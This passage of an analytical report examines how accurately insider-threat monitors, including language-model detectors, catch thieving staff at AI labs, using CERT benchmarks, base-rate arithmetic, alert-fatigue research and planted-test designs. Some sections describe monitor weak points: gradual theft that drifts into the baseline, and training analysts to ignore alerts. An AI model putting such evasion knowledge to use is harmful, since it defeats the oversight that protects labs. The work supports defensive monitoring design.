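Researchers measured many of the published accuracy figures for language models at this task on CERT, a dataset of simulated staff records. Version 4.2 simulates 1,000 employees over about a year and a half. Version 5.2 simulates 2,000 and has nearly 80 million records. Its 99 malicious insiders follow four scripts: one for leaking data, two for stealing intellectual property and one for sabotage.

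Three recent systems got very different results on version 5.2:

| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 94.5% | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 97.5% | 99.3% | 1.9% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | 48.6% | 94.5% | about 86% |

The table shows how much a score on CERT depends on how the researchers set up the test. The three teams picked different samples from the dataset and counted different things, so the table is not a ranking of the systems.

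Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, on labelled attacks. They tested it on employees it had not trained on, but the attacks in CERT all follow the same few scripts, so the model had already seen the kinds of theft it was looking for. A real lab may have hardly any known thefts to train on. Kong and colleagues also used a mix in which about one session in five was malicious. Precision would be much lower in a real workforce, where malicious insiders are rare.

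A general model needs no special training, so a lab can start using one straight away and swap in a better one later. Li and colleagues used general models, although they also used 4,000 labelled records from version 4.2 of CERT to improve the prompt. Their system can combine the votes of several models, giving more weight to those that did well in testing. But its headline scores on each version of CERT are identical to those of the best single model, and a different model was best each time.

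The Qwen-based model that came top on version 5.2 of the simulation wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of harmless records there, but 16.3 per cent on version 4.2. A score that changes this much between versions of one simulation is a poor guide to how the model would do at a real company.

In their August 2026 study, Alghamdi and colleagues used no labelled examples. One model reads ten events at a time and scores them from 0 to 1 on seventeen risk indicators, such as after-hours activity, use of USB drives and access that doesn't fit the person's job. Another model reads those scores in order, without seeing the logs, and decides which stretches of activity are malicious. The idea is that a model does better when it doesn't have to interpret the logs and reach a decision in one step.

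The best version beat chance, but not by much. Its F1 was 0.64, and a system that flagged everything would have scored 0.63, because 46 per cent of the stretches in the main test were malicious. The best attempt at having a model judge raw log entries directly scored 0.31.

The test was hard because all the innocent periods came from insiders' own records, close to an attack. Ordinary staff might well set off fewer false alarms. Still, the result is weak evidence that the indicators can distinguish an insider's malicious hours from their normal ones.

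### Newer simulations

CERT's innocent employees are also unrealistic. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that they behave according to simple probabilities, which makes them far more predictable than real staff. A detector trained on such predictable behavior will perform better on CERT than in a real workplace.

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate how realistic log entries from several datasets looked. The CERT dataset averaged 1.78 out of 5, while records from a competition between teams of university students averaged 4.25.

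Yu and colleagues then built a simulation in which language models play the staff of a games developer, a finance firm and a hospital. Each company has twenty employees who plan their days, hold meetings and write to each other for a month. Some also carry out attacks, drawn from fifteen types that include theft, fraud and sabotage. The experts rated these records 4.20 on average.

According to the paper's summary, existing detectors' average F1 fell from 0.99 on CERT to 0.83 on the new data. The detailed results are lower, with the four detectors scoring between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new companies. The drop is large in both sets of figures, which is evidence that CERT is too easy. But none of the four detectors was a language model, so the results don't show how far a language model's score would fall.

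Even with more realistic text, a simulation's designers still decide what theft and innocent work look like, so a good score shows only that the monitor can recognise their idea of an insider. At a real lab, someone might open another team's files because of a reorganisation, a sick colleague or curiosity, and a simulation won't include these reasons unless its designers thought of them.

Simulated insiders also don't study the monitor and change their plans in response. When language models write the messages, the test can't show how well a monitor would handle the jokes, grudges and half-finished sentences in a real company chat.

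### Tests on real staff

Google has published a test of the AI monitor Facade on a real workforce. Fifteen volunteers made searches that left 980 records among the normal activity of more than 100,000 employees. Kantchelian and colleagues found that if analysts had checked ten people a day, Facade would have led them to three or four of the fifteen.

That is far below the recall of 90 per cent or more that language models get on CERT, but this test is much closer to the real job because the innocent activity was real and the volunteers chose their own methods. But the volunteers were only acting, and their instructions suited Facade.

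The test also assumes that analysts recognise an attacker whenever they check one. Google's investigator questioned Ding and then closed the case, which suggests that the assumption is optimistic.

Facade isn't a language model, and there seems to be no published test of a language model's accuracy on real staff. The closest is a study of Xiaohongshu's system by Li and colleagues, who report that it reduced the logs that security staff had to review by about 90 per cent. Their data from the company were 10,000 alerts from Microsoft's security software, collected over two months in 2024. Such alerts often concern an infected or outdated computer rather than an employee's conduct. They don't give the system's accuracy on these alerts, so the 90 per cent that nobody had to read could have included real thefts.

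## Setting the alert threshold when real insiders are rare

Many monitors give each person a score, and the lab chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious insiders but also flags more innocent people. Malicious insiders are so rare that almost everyone flagged can be innocent, even when the threshold seems strict.

Suppose a frontier lab has 3,000 staff, roughly OpenAI's size when The Information reported on it, and that three of them are malicious, which is a guess. Suppose also that the lab's monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2.1 per cent, the rate most models reached in OrgForge-IT.

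When this monitor reviews all 3,000 staff once, it flags on average 2.7 of the three insiders and about 63 of the 2,997 innocent staff, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts are for real insiders.

### Working out precision

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a lab of any size. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

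The top line is the share of all staff who are malicious and flagged. The bottom line adds the share who are innocent and flagged, so it covers everyone with an alert. For this lab:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.021) = 0.041

Better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught all three insiders would still have a precision of only 4.5 per cent, because the 63 innocent people would still be on the list. To reach a chosen precision p, the lab has to bring the false-positive rate down to:

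f = b × r × (1 − p) / (p × (1 − b))

To reach a precision of 50 per cent, the monitor could flag only about 0.09 per cent of innocent staff, or fewer than three people per review. It would need to cut its false alert rate by a factor of about 23 without losing any recall.

Two of the inputs are very uncertain. The 2.1 per cent false-alert rate comes from a single false alert in Flynt's small simulation, a result statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 11 per cent. At this lab, that would mean flagging between 2 and 330 innocent people. Nobody knows the base rate either. With one malicious insider instead of three, precision would be 1.4 per cent, and with thirty it would be 30 per cent.

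The formula also shows how far a published precision figure could fall at a real lab. Li and colleagues report 93 per cent precision on one version of the CERT records, but their figures imply that nearly one record in four was malicious. At our lab's lower base rate, the same monitor would have a precision of about 4 per cent.

### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge evidence like this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. It starts with the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

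The article's next example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With a hundred false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be right, and according to the article, people would by then have stopped caring about them.

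Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so the evidence on how much precision analysts need comes from research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before it stops giving useful alarms, and that most have already stopped trusting it by the time half its alarms are wrong. The 50 per cent precision target in our example is therefore fairly lenient, though security analysts may differ from the operators in those studies.

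### Twelve reviews a year

A lab would review its staff repeatedly. If it reviews everyone monthly and the errors are independent from month to month, the chance that an innocent person gets through the year without an alert is 0.979¹², or about 78 per cent. The monitor would therefore flag about 22 per cent of innocent staff, roughly 670 people, at least once a year.

The monitor's errors probably aren't independent from month to month, because people keep their habits. Someone who works nights in March is likely to work nights in April. If the errors repeated perfectly, the monitor would flag the same 63 people every month. Far fewer people would come under suspicion than if the errors were independent, but after a year each would have twelve alerts on file, and an analyst might mistake the repetition for evidence.

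Either way, the lab gets about 755 false alerts a year while looking for three insiders. Precision also falls as the lab finds them. If analysts recognise the 2.7 insiders flagged in January, only 0.3 remain in February, and fewer than one in 200 of that month's alerts will point to a real insider.

Reviewing people less often would reduce false alerts, but it would also give thieves more time. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding by Carnegie Mellon researchers that about two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. A yearly review would find most of those cases long after they were over.

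### Adding a second review

A person or another model could check each alert before the lab acts on it. Suppose this second review clears 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged and keeps 95 per cent of the insiders. About 6.3 innocent people and 2.6 insiders remain, so precision rises to about 29 per cent, while overall recall drops only from 90 to 85.5 per cent.

That is a big improvement for little loss, but it assumes that the two reviews make independent errors, and often they don't. The first review selects people whose records look odd, and the second reads those same records. If a manager asked for the weekend work in an unlogged conversation, both reviewers lack the fact that would clear the employee. Models trained on similar text may also reason in similar ways, and a reviewer who sees the first verdict may go along with it.

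Suppose half of the false alerts are of this kind, and the second review clears none of them but still clears 90 per cent of the rest. About 35 innocent people stay on the list, and precision is only 7 per cent.

OrgForge-IT contains both kinds of error. Llama 3.3 70B escalated 39 innocent people, then cleared all but one after it had their full records. The exception was Chris, the employee with the hijacked account. If a lab had asked the nine other models for a second opinion on him, seven would have agreed with the mistake, including models from American, French and Chinese companies.

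A second reviewer is most useful with new evidence, such as the flagged employee's calendar, a device record or a manager's account of the project. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second should also help. Goldberg and colleagues tried to get some independence between software checks by combining many anomaly detectors, choosing ones whose scores had little in common with those already included. On average, the combination came within about 5 per cent of the best single detector, which changed from month to month. But all the detectors used the same company's logs, so none of them could take account of a fact the logs didn't record.

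Human reviewers make mistakes as well. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested twelve employees of a security operations centre, the team that handles a company's security alerts, on real alarms. They correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83 per cent of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. If the lab's analysts were right 83 per cent of the time about guilty and innocent people alike, their review would raise precision to about 17 per cent. The study's sample was small and came from one centre, and judging colleagues is probably harder than judging network alarms.

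### Tests on a real company's logs

Apart from Google's test of Facade, the best public evidence on false alarms in a real workforce is more than a decade old. The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded tests on the records of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. Software on their computers logged about 1,000 actions per person per day, including emails, instant messages, file access and printing. A separate team then added invented misconduct to the records of about 0.2 per cent of the users (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*).

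The detectors scored each user-day, meaning one person's activity on one day. The records for September 2012 contained 98 user-days with planted misconduct, in which small groups conspired to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm, or users tried to evade the logging software. The table compares two of the detectors by how many of these 98 days an analyst would have found by checking the highest-scoring days first.

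| User-days checked | Detector built for group theft | General anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 2 |
| 100 | 12 | 2 |
| 500 | 43 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 48 | 72 |

An analyst with time for 500 checks would have found 43 planted days with the specialised detector and only three with the general one. Yet the general detector did better on a standard measure, the chance that a randomly chosen planted day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with 97 per cent against 81 per cent. A lab should therefore judge a monitor by how many real threats it finds within the number of alerts its analysts can investigate.

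The specialised detector had an advantage because its designers had in mind a kind of theft very similar to the one the other team happened to plant. Even so, 41 of the 50 days it ranked highest were false alarms. A precision of 18 per cent is good for such rare events, but it is still well below 50 per cent.

An analyst doesn't need to find every bad day, since one good lead can expose the rest, and later results were more encouraging by this measure. Goldberg and colleagues report that for two planted conspiracies in October 2012, the best detector ranked the first relevant user-days 13th and 17th out of about 150,000. But they chose the best detector afterwards, and a company looking for real thieves wouldn't know which one to trust.

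The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't measure true precision, recall or false-alarm rates. They knew which misconduct they had planted but not whether any real employees had committed any, so they would have counted a real thief caught by the software as a false alarm.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) shows the same trade-off on the CERT records of simulated staff, which the paper mistakenly describes as real company data. Its method cut false alerts from about 80 a day to 6. Another method in the comparison produced fewer than one false alert every two days, but it detected almost no insiders.

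No frontier lab or security vendor seems to have published an audited false-positive rate for user-behaviour analytics or data loss prevention on a real workforce. The nearest recent figures come from a company that monitors its employees' sessions with AI agents. *ADR* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of the sessions sent to human analysts were real problems and 49 per cent were false alarms. In the other 17 per cent, the software correctly spotted attack-like behaviour, mostly by the company's own security testers.

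A precision of 34 per cent is far above our lab's 4 per cent, but the most common real problem was an exposed password or key, which is usually an accident. Careless mistakes are much more common than theft, and this higher base rate raises precision. The same software could still be wrong nearly every time it flagged someone as a spy.

### Alert fatigue

Security staff who see too many false alarms stop giving each alert proper attention, a problem known as alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, defines fatigue as occurring when, for example, the share of alerts left unjudged exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. The survey lists the base-rate problem, which Axelsson described more than twenty years earlier, as one of the main causes.

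Reported numbers of daily security alerts vary enormously. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest near 1,000, but notes that other reports go above 10,000 and that there is no standard benchmark. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on the logs of a US supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. The centre's network software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which another system handled automatically. Only about 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

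These alerts were mostly about outsiders, so they are weak evidence of how often a staff monitor would be wrong, but better evidence of what false alarms consist of. Between 2020 and 2022, at least 27 per cent of the centre's alerts were failed attacks. Another 49 per cent were benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly spotted something that had a legitimate explanation. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also said that most so-called false positives were benign triggers.

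An alert that an engineer downloaded 400 gigabytes at 2 a.m. can be accurate even if the engineer is innocent. A better detector of unusual downloads won't fix this, because the staff monitor needs evidence of why the engineer did it.

Our lab's monitor produces only about 66 alerts a month, fewer than a supercomputing centre's, but each one concerns a colleague and may require hours of reading. About 23 of every 24 are false alarms. Analysts who know this will be tempted to close cases quickly, including a real insider's. Yang and colleagues give the example of Target, the American retailer, whose security team received warnings of a major data breach and did not act on them.

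In a survey reported in Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, hundreds of security professionals also complained that false positives cause burnout and let real threats through. The survey came from Vectra, which sells threat-detection software, so it is weaker evidence than the logs.

An insider can take advantage of alert fatigue. Axelsson mentions old advice about defeating burglar alarms by breaking in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An employee who sets off several harmless alerts over a few months could likewise teach analysts to ignore the next one.

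Switching off the noisiest rules reduces false positives but leaves some activity unmonitored. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), exceptions that security teams add to suppress false positives accumulate and tend to stay in place. A lab that exempts a shared folder during a busy project may still be ignoring that folder two years later. A system that produces too many alerts can also miss real attacks. At the supercomputing centre, four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the logs raised no alert.

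### Why researchers look suspicious

A false-positive rate of 2.1 per cent is an average, and the false alerts won't be spread evenly across the staff. An accountant mostly opens the same kinds of file during the same hours. An AI researcher might start a training run in the afternoon, check on it at 3 a.m., copy several large files to another cluster, and move to a new project the following week. A typical list of warning signs for theft includes each of these.

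The supercomputing centre had this problem. Its researchers legitimately logged in from other countries, which made it hard to write a rule that would catch stolen accounts. Joint projects with other institutions put outside websites on the centre's own machines, which alone set off 1.4 million alerts. At the company in *ADR*, the false alarms came largely from complex sessions, such as when staff had an AI agent analyse a large codebase, which is routine work at a frontier lab.

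Suppose the monitor's false-positive rate is 8 per cent for the lab's 500 innocent researchers and 0.9 per cent for its other innocent staff. The average is still 2.1 per cent, but about 40 of the 63 false alerts in each review concern researchers. If reviews are monthly and errors are independent from one review to the next, the monitor wrongly flags nearly two-thirds of these researchers at least once in a year.

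Some overseers would probably have even higher rates, because their job can include trying to break into the lab's systems, getting models to produce dangerous material, or reading other teams' results. The 17 per cent of alerts in *ADR* that were accurate but harmless came mainly from people doing this sort of work.

Comparing researchers with other researchers should remove many of these alerts, but it works less well for a small team whose work resembles nobody else's. The lab could also give the monitor a list of current projects and approved tests. It shouldn't exempt the testers from monitoring, because the monitor would then raise no alert if one of them stole something.

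### What a false alert costs and what a missed theft costs

At 4 per cent precision, the monitor flags about 23 innocent people for every insider. Checking its alerts is still worthwhile if catching one insider's theft prevents more harm than those false alerts cause.

If clearing an innocent person costs $5,000 in staff time, the 63 false alerts in one review cost $315,000, or about $117,000 for each insider caught. A frontier lab's model weights are worth far more than that. On these illustrative figures, the lab should set the threshold low and accept the false alerts.

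This is a strong argument, and it is probably why security teams tolerate so many false alarms, but it leaves a lot out. The $5,000 covers the analyst's time but not the harm to the person investigated, which can be severe if an alert leads to a wrongful accusation. The calculation also holds only if analysts investigate the 66th alert as carefully as the first and find the theft in time to stop it. Most insiders won't be stealing the weights, and someone who takes a few internal documents may cause less damage than months of suspicion among the staff.

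An overall average can also hide the point where lowering the threshold stops being worthwhile. In the DARPA-funded test, an analyst using the specialised detector who went from 50 checks to 500 would have found 34 more planted days, with about 12 false alarms for each. Going from 500 to 5,000 would have found only five more, with about 900 false alarms for each. The lab should keep lowering the threshold only while catching one more insider justifies flagging the extra innocent people.

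The harm a false alert does also depends on how the lab responds to it. If the software only checks whether a manager approved a download, a false alert does almost no harm, so the threshold for that check can be low. The threshold should be much higher for letting an analyst read someone's private messages, and higher still for questioning or suspending them. A lab that uses a single threshold for all of these will either skip simple checks that could catch a thief or treat dozens of innocent people as suspects.

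The lab can also raise the base rate by monitoring fewer people. Suppose only 200 of its staff can copy the model weights, and two of the three insiders are among them. If the monitor reviews only those 200, its precision is about 30 per cent, roughly the same as the second review's under its most favourable assumptions. The lab would miss the third insider, who can't copy the weights, but the monitor would wrongly flag about four people per review instead of 63.

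## Finding out what the monitor misses

An analyst can count false alarms by checking which alerts had innocent explanations. Misses are harder to count, because the lab doesn't know about a theft that raises no alert and that nobody reports. The traces may sit in the logs for more than a year without anyone recognising them as theft, as Linwei Ding's uploads did at Google.

Recall measured on known cases is usually too high, because the monitor itself often brings those cases to light. Suppose ten employees steal from a lab, which learns of four of them because its monitor flagged them. The monitor's recall on known cases is 100 per cent, but its true recall is 40 per cent. Adding cases discovered in other ways makes the figure more accurate, but it may still be too high if those thieves were unusually careless or unlucky.

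Simulations avoid this problem because their designers know about every theft. The MOLE benchmark (September 2026) simulates a frontier lab in which AI agents run the accounts, and the best monitor in one comparison missed nearly half of completed harm. But a simulation can only test for misses in the kinds of records it includes. Flynt points out that the CERT dataset has no logs from login services and no traces of social engineering or of files being gathered on a computer before someone takes them out. A monitor's recall on CERT therefore can't show how often it would miss a case like Chris's, the simulated employee whose account was hijacked.

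### How insider wrongdoing comes to light

In most of the cases researchers have collected, a person noticed something wrong before any software did. The *Insider Threat Study* (2008) by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT team reviewed 52 incidents at American technology and telecoms companies between 1996 and 2002. Manual procedures alone detected 80 per cent of them, and a mixture of manual and automated procedures detected another 16 per cent. People outside the security team, such as customers and supervisors, detected 74 per cent. The figure was 71 per cent in the two organisations' separate *Insider Threat Study* of 49 sabotage cases, though the two samples probably overlap.

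System logs became useful once someone was investigating. Investigators used them to identify the culprit in 67 per cent of the technology and telecoms incidents. At the chemicals company DuPont, for example, an employee began downloading documents in bulk in August 2005 and announced in December that he was leaving. IT staff detected the downloads only after the announcement, according to TaoSecurity's *Combat Insider Threats with Nontechnical Means* (2007).

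A later study, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), covers 80 cases of fraud in the American financial sector, 67 of them by insiders. Audits uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds for which the means of detection was known. Other non-technical means, such as customers' complaints and co-workers' suspicions, uncovered 39 per cent, and software uncovered 6 per cent. None of the employees who noticed a fraud worked in IT.

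People were also slow to detect the fraud, with victims taking almost 32 months on average. In one case, a temporary bank worker stole twelve customers' cash deposits over three months, and the bank didn't investigate until all twelve had complained.

The most recent figures come from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the global report of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. These are some of the ways in which the frauds first came to light:

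| First detected by | Share of cases | Median time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

Tips exposed about fourteen times as many frauds as automated monitoring did. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. If a monitor makes staff less willing to give tips, a lab could therefore detect fewer insider threats with the monitor than without it.

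Low use of the software probably doesn't explain the 3 per cent. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 82 per cent of organisations said they used at least one kind of data analytics against fraud. The two reports cover different samples, and an organisation that runs one spreadsheet check a year could count among the 82 per cent. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the usual tools miss most of what investigators eventually find.

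The table also supports monitoring. Automated monitoring typically took seven months to detect the frauds it found, compared with twelve for tips. Part of that difference may arise because software probably finds the simple, repetitive frauds, which are easier to catch early. Even so, a five-month difference should matter to a lab that is worried about its model weights.

### What the case files leave out

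These figures may understate how much fraud software stops. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that technology may have stopped some frauds before they did any damage, in which case the police would not have heard of them and the researchers would have had no files on them. The 6 per cent that software caught is a share only of the frauds serious enough to reach the Secret Service.

Companies keep many other cases private. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which organisations handled 72 per cent of insider events internally, without lawyers or police. If a frontier lab quietly dismissed a researcher for copying files, other labs would learn nothing from the case.

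Hanley and colleagues had 64 thefts of intellectual property and selected the 50 that were likely to have left technical traces. That made sense for a study of technical traces, but anyone who tested a monitor on those 50 cases would leave out thefts it had little chance of detecting.

Some insider crimes are also easier to discover than others. People tend to notice sabotage because something stops working. In the technology and telecoms study, which included a lot of sabotage, 86 per cent of incidents came to light only after a system failed or something in it looked wrong. Fraud leaves money missing from the accounts, and often a customer who wants it back. But when someone copies model weights, the originals stay in place and keep working. No customer loses anything, so there would be none of the complaints that exposed so many bank frauds. Thefts of copied files probably go undetected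 more often than thefts of money, though nobody has the data to show by how much.

### Why insiders get past the software

An employee may have learned in training how the company protects its files, which an outsider would have to find out. ISA's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2005) warns that insiders often know the weak points too, including policies that nobody enforces. One employee in the sabotage study told management about a security flaw. Management never fixed it, and he used it against the company after he lost his job.

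Some of the staff being monitored at a frontier lab will have built the logging system or chosen the monitor's threshold. A lab can keep the exact rules from most employees, but not from the people who maintain them. A second team could at least review changes to the rules and check on the people who make them.

Most insiders already have access to the systems they misuse. In a study of insider crime at banks and other financial firms, 87 per cent of the incidents used legitimate user commands and 78 per cent of the insiders were authorised users with active accounts, according to CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004). In the technology and telecoms study, only half had authorised access at the time, largely because many had already left the company. A data loss prevention rule can block a forbidden transfer, but it has little to act on when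 an employee is allowed to open a file and misuses it later.

Working late is a common warning sign, but on this evidence a poor one. The technology and telecoms insiders acted during normal working hours 51 per cent of the time. Of the 50 thefts that Hanley and colleagues studied, almost half took place in business hours and only 20 per cent outside them, though the timing of many others was unknown. A monitor that relies heavily on the time of day would miss many thieves and flag researchers who work at night.

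Slow wrongdoing is especially hard for user-behaviour analytics to detect, because a gradual change can become part of the baseline. Cummings and colleagues found that frauds lasting 32 months or more caused average damage of about $479,000, while shorter ones caused about $383,000. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for other employees, perhaps because managers had better access and fewer people checking their work.

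A lab can limit this drift by also comparing each person's activity with a fixed earlier period, or with an absolute limit on how much of a sensitive collection one person may open in a year. Both checks would produce false alarms whenever someone's job changes, but without either, the monitor would miss someone who steals slowly enough for the baseline to adapt.

Some information leaves without creating a record. Cummings and colleagues describe insiders who passed customers' details to accomplices by such low-tech means that no software could have detected the transfer. Investigators caught them by working backwards from accounts that staff had flagged by hand. Frontier labs have the added difficulty that a researcher who understands a training method can explain it to a rival from memory. The lab then loses the secret, but the loss can't be counted as a miss for a monitor of staff records,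 because there was no record to check.

### Planting test cases

The most direct way to estimate the miss rate is to stage thefts and count how many the monitor catches. A few staff members, with written permission, take dummy files. Fifteen volunteers at Google did something similar when the company tested Facade. The security analysts shouldn't know when the exercise is running, because they would read alerts more carefully than usual. Someone senior should be told, so that the company doesn't suspend a volunteer or call the police.

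The testers write down what they took and when, then compare their notes with the alerts. They should also record what the analysts did. Suppose the monitor flags 15 of 20 planted cases and the analysts wrongly close three of those as harmless. The monitor's recall is 75 per cent, but the lab would have stopped only 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent. Ding's interview in December 2023 shows why the second number matters.

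The choice of planted cases largely determines the result. If the monitor's designers write the cases, they will tend to plant thefts they have already thought of. A better test includes some people who know the system well and others who know nothing about it, and has some of them take files from their own team.

Slow thefts are harder to imitate. A lab that wants an answer by the end of the quarter will plant thefts that take days or weeks, while the frauds in the financial study went on for years. The lab could instead insert invented records into a year of old logs, as the team in the DARPA-funded tests did with a month of real logs, so that a slow theft takes no longer to test than a fast one. But the invented records have to fit the person's real work, and a monitor may flag them only because they look artificial.

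Volunteers also know they won't be punished, so they may be bolder than a real thief, who has a career to lose. Or they may be lazier, because nobody is paying them for the files. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### What 15 out of 20 tells a lab

Catching 15 of 20 planted cases gives an estimated recall of 75 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could be quite different. A lab can find the plausible range by asking which values of recall would make its result very surprising. If r is the monitor's true recall and the cases are independent, the chance of catching 15 or more is:

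P(15 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 15 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 20 cases the monitor catches. When r is 0.51, the chance of catching 15 or more is only about 2.5 per cent, so a recall much below 51 per cent is hard to reconcile with the result. A monitor with a recall of 91 per cent would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of catching 15 or fewer. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall is therefore 51 to 91 per cent.

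To see what that means for real thefts, suppose the monitor has caught three real insiders. The number it missed is roughly 3 × (1 − r) / r:

| True recall | Miss rate | Insiders missed for every three caught |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 91% | 9% | 0.3 |

So the same test result could come from a monitor that misses almost no thieves or from one that misses about half of them. The 90 per cent recall assumed earlier for the lab with 3,000 staff is only just inside that range.

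Adding cases narrows the range slowly. If the monitor caught 150 out of 200, the interval would still run from about 68 to 81 per cent. Few labs could stage 200 thefts with volunteers, so a test that large would need invented records. If the monitor caught 20 out of 20, a miss rate as high as about 17 per cent would still be possible. Google's exercise also leaves a wide range, since finding four of its fifteen volunteers is compatible with a recall anywhere from 8 to 55 per cent.

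Small tests also can't reliably show whether a new monitor is better than the old one. Suppose the old version catches 15 of 20 cases and an update catches 18 of 20 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, their seven misses would still split at least as unevenly as five and two about 40 per cent of the time. Running both versions on the same cases is fairer, because neither can get an easier set.

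The interval accounts only for chance variation. It assumes the planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones, which is the bigger uncertainty. Suppose ten of the 20 were quick bulk copies, all of which the monitor caught, and ten were slow thefts, of which it caught five. The 75 per cent is then an average of 100 and 50, and would change if the testers had chosen a different mix. If most real thieves are slow, the lab should expect a recall nearer to 50 per cent. With only ten slow cases, the interval for that figure is very wide, from 19 to 81 per cent.

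A lab can easily raise its monitor's overall recall by planting more of the easy cases. It should therefore report the results for each kind of theft separately, with the counts, and make most of its next batch of planted cases the kind the monitor did worst on.

### Decoys and cases found in other ways

A decoy file is a fake that looks valuable and that nobody needs to open for work. If someone opens it, the lab has a reason to ask why, whatever that person's normal activity looks like. Each incident is also a small test of the monitor. If the lab finds that an employee who opened a decoy had been stealing for months, it can check whether the monitor raised an alert earlier. The monitor shouldn't have the list of decoys, because its alerts would then no longer be separate evidence.

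Decoys catch people who go looking around. They are unlikely to catch a researcher who takes only the files they use every day, and Facade has the same weakness. Some innocent people will open decoys out of curiosity, and so will search tools and AI agents working through a repository on someone's behalf. Investigators therefore need to find out why a decoy was opened before they treat it as a case.

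A lab can also test its monitor on past cases. Suppose tips, audits and decoys exposed twelve thieves in the three years before the lab had a monitor. The lab runs the new monitor over the stored logs from those years, ending each person's records on the day before anyone first suspected them. The monitor flags three of the twelve. Investigators then follow up its other alerts and confirm eight previously unknown thieves.

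The lab now knows of 20 thieves, eight of them only because the monitor flagged them. The other twelve came to light in other ways, and the monitor flagged three of those, which gives an estimated recall of 25 per cent. With only twelve cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. Counting all 20 thieves, of whom the monitor flagged eleven, would give 55 per cent, but that is a worse estimate because it includes cases that are known only when the monitor succeeds.

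Ecologists use the same overlap to estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest, a method known as capture–recapture. If the monitor and the other methods find thieves independently, the estimated total is:

total = (found by monitor × found by other methods) / found by both = (11 × 12) / 3 = 44

The lab knows of 20 thieves, so about 24 would remain undiscovered. The estimated total would be 36 with one more thief in the overlap and 60 with one fewer.

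The two kinds of detection probably aren't independent, because a careless thief is more likely both to set off the monitor and to make a colleague suspicious. That enlarges the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so 44 is better read as a rough minimum. The calculation also leaves out any thief whom neither the software nor a colleague could ever have noticed.

The test also fails if the monitor has already been exposed to the cases. Engineers who tuned it on those twelve cases can't then use them to measure its recall, and a language model may have been trained on news coverage of any case that became public. If Google tested a monitor on Ding's uploads, for example, a model that recognised the name could flag them without detecting anything suspicious in the activity itself.

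## From an alert to an accusation

Once the monitor flags someone, the lab has to find out whether that person did anything wrong. A careful lab checks the raw records, looks for innocent explanations, interviews the person, makes a decision and allows an appeal. In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 staff, about 23 of every 24 people the monitor flags are innocent, so investigators should expect to clear nearly everyone they investigate.

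### Five steps and how they fail

In OrgForge-IT, a colleague hijacks the account of a simulated employee named Chris. The login records show that the suspicious session doesn't fit Chris's usual habits, but an investigator who reads only the monitor's summary may miss this, because a summary of the case for guilt will mostly cite the records that support it.

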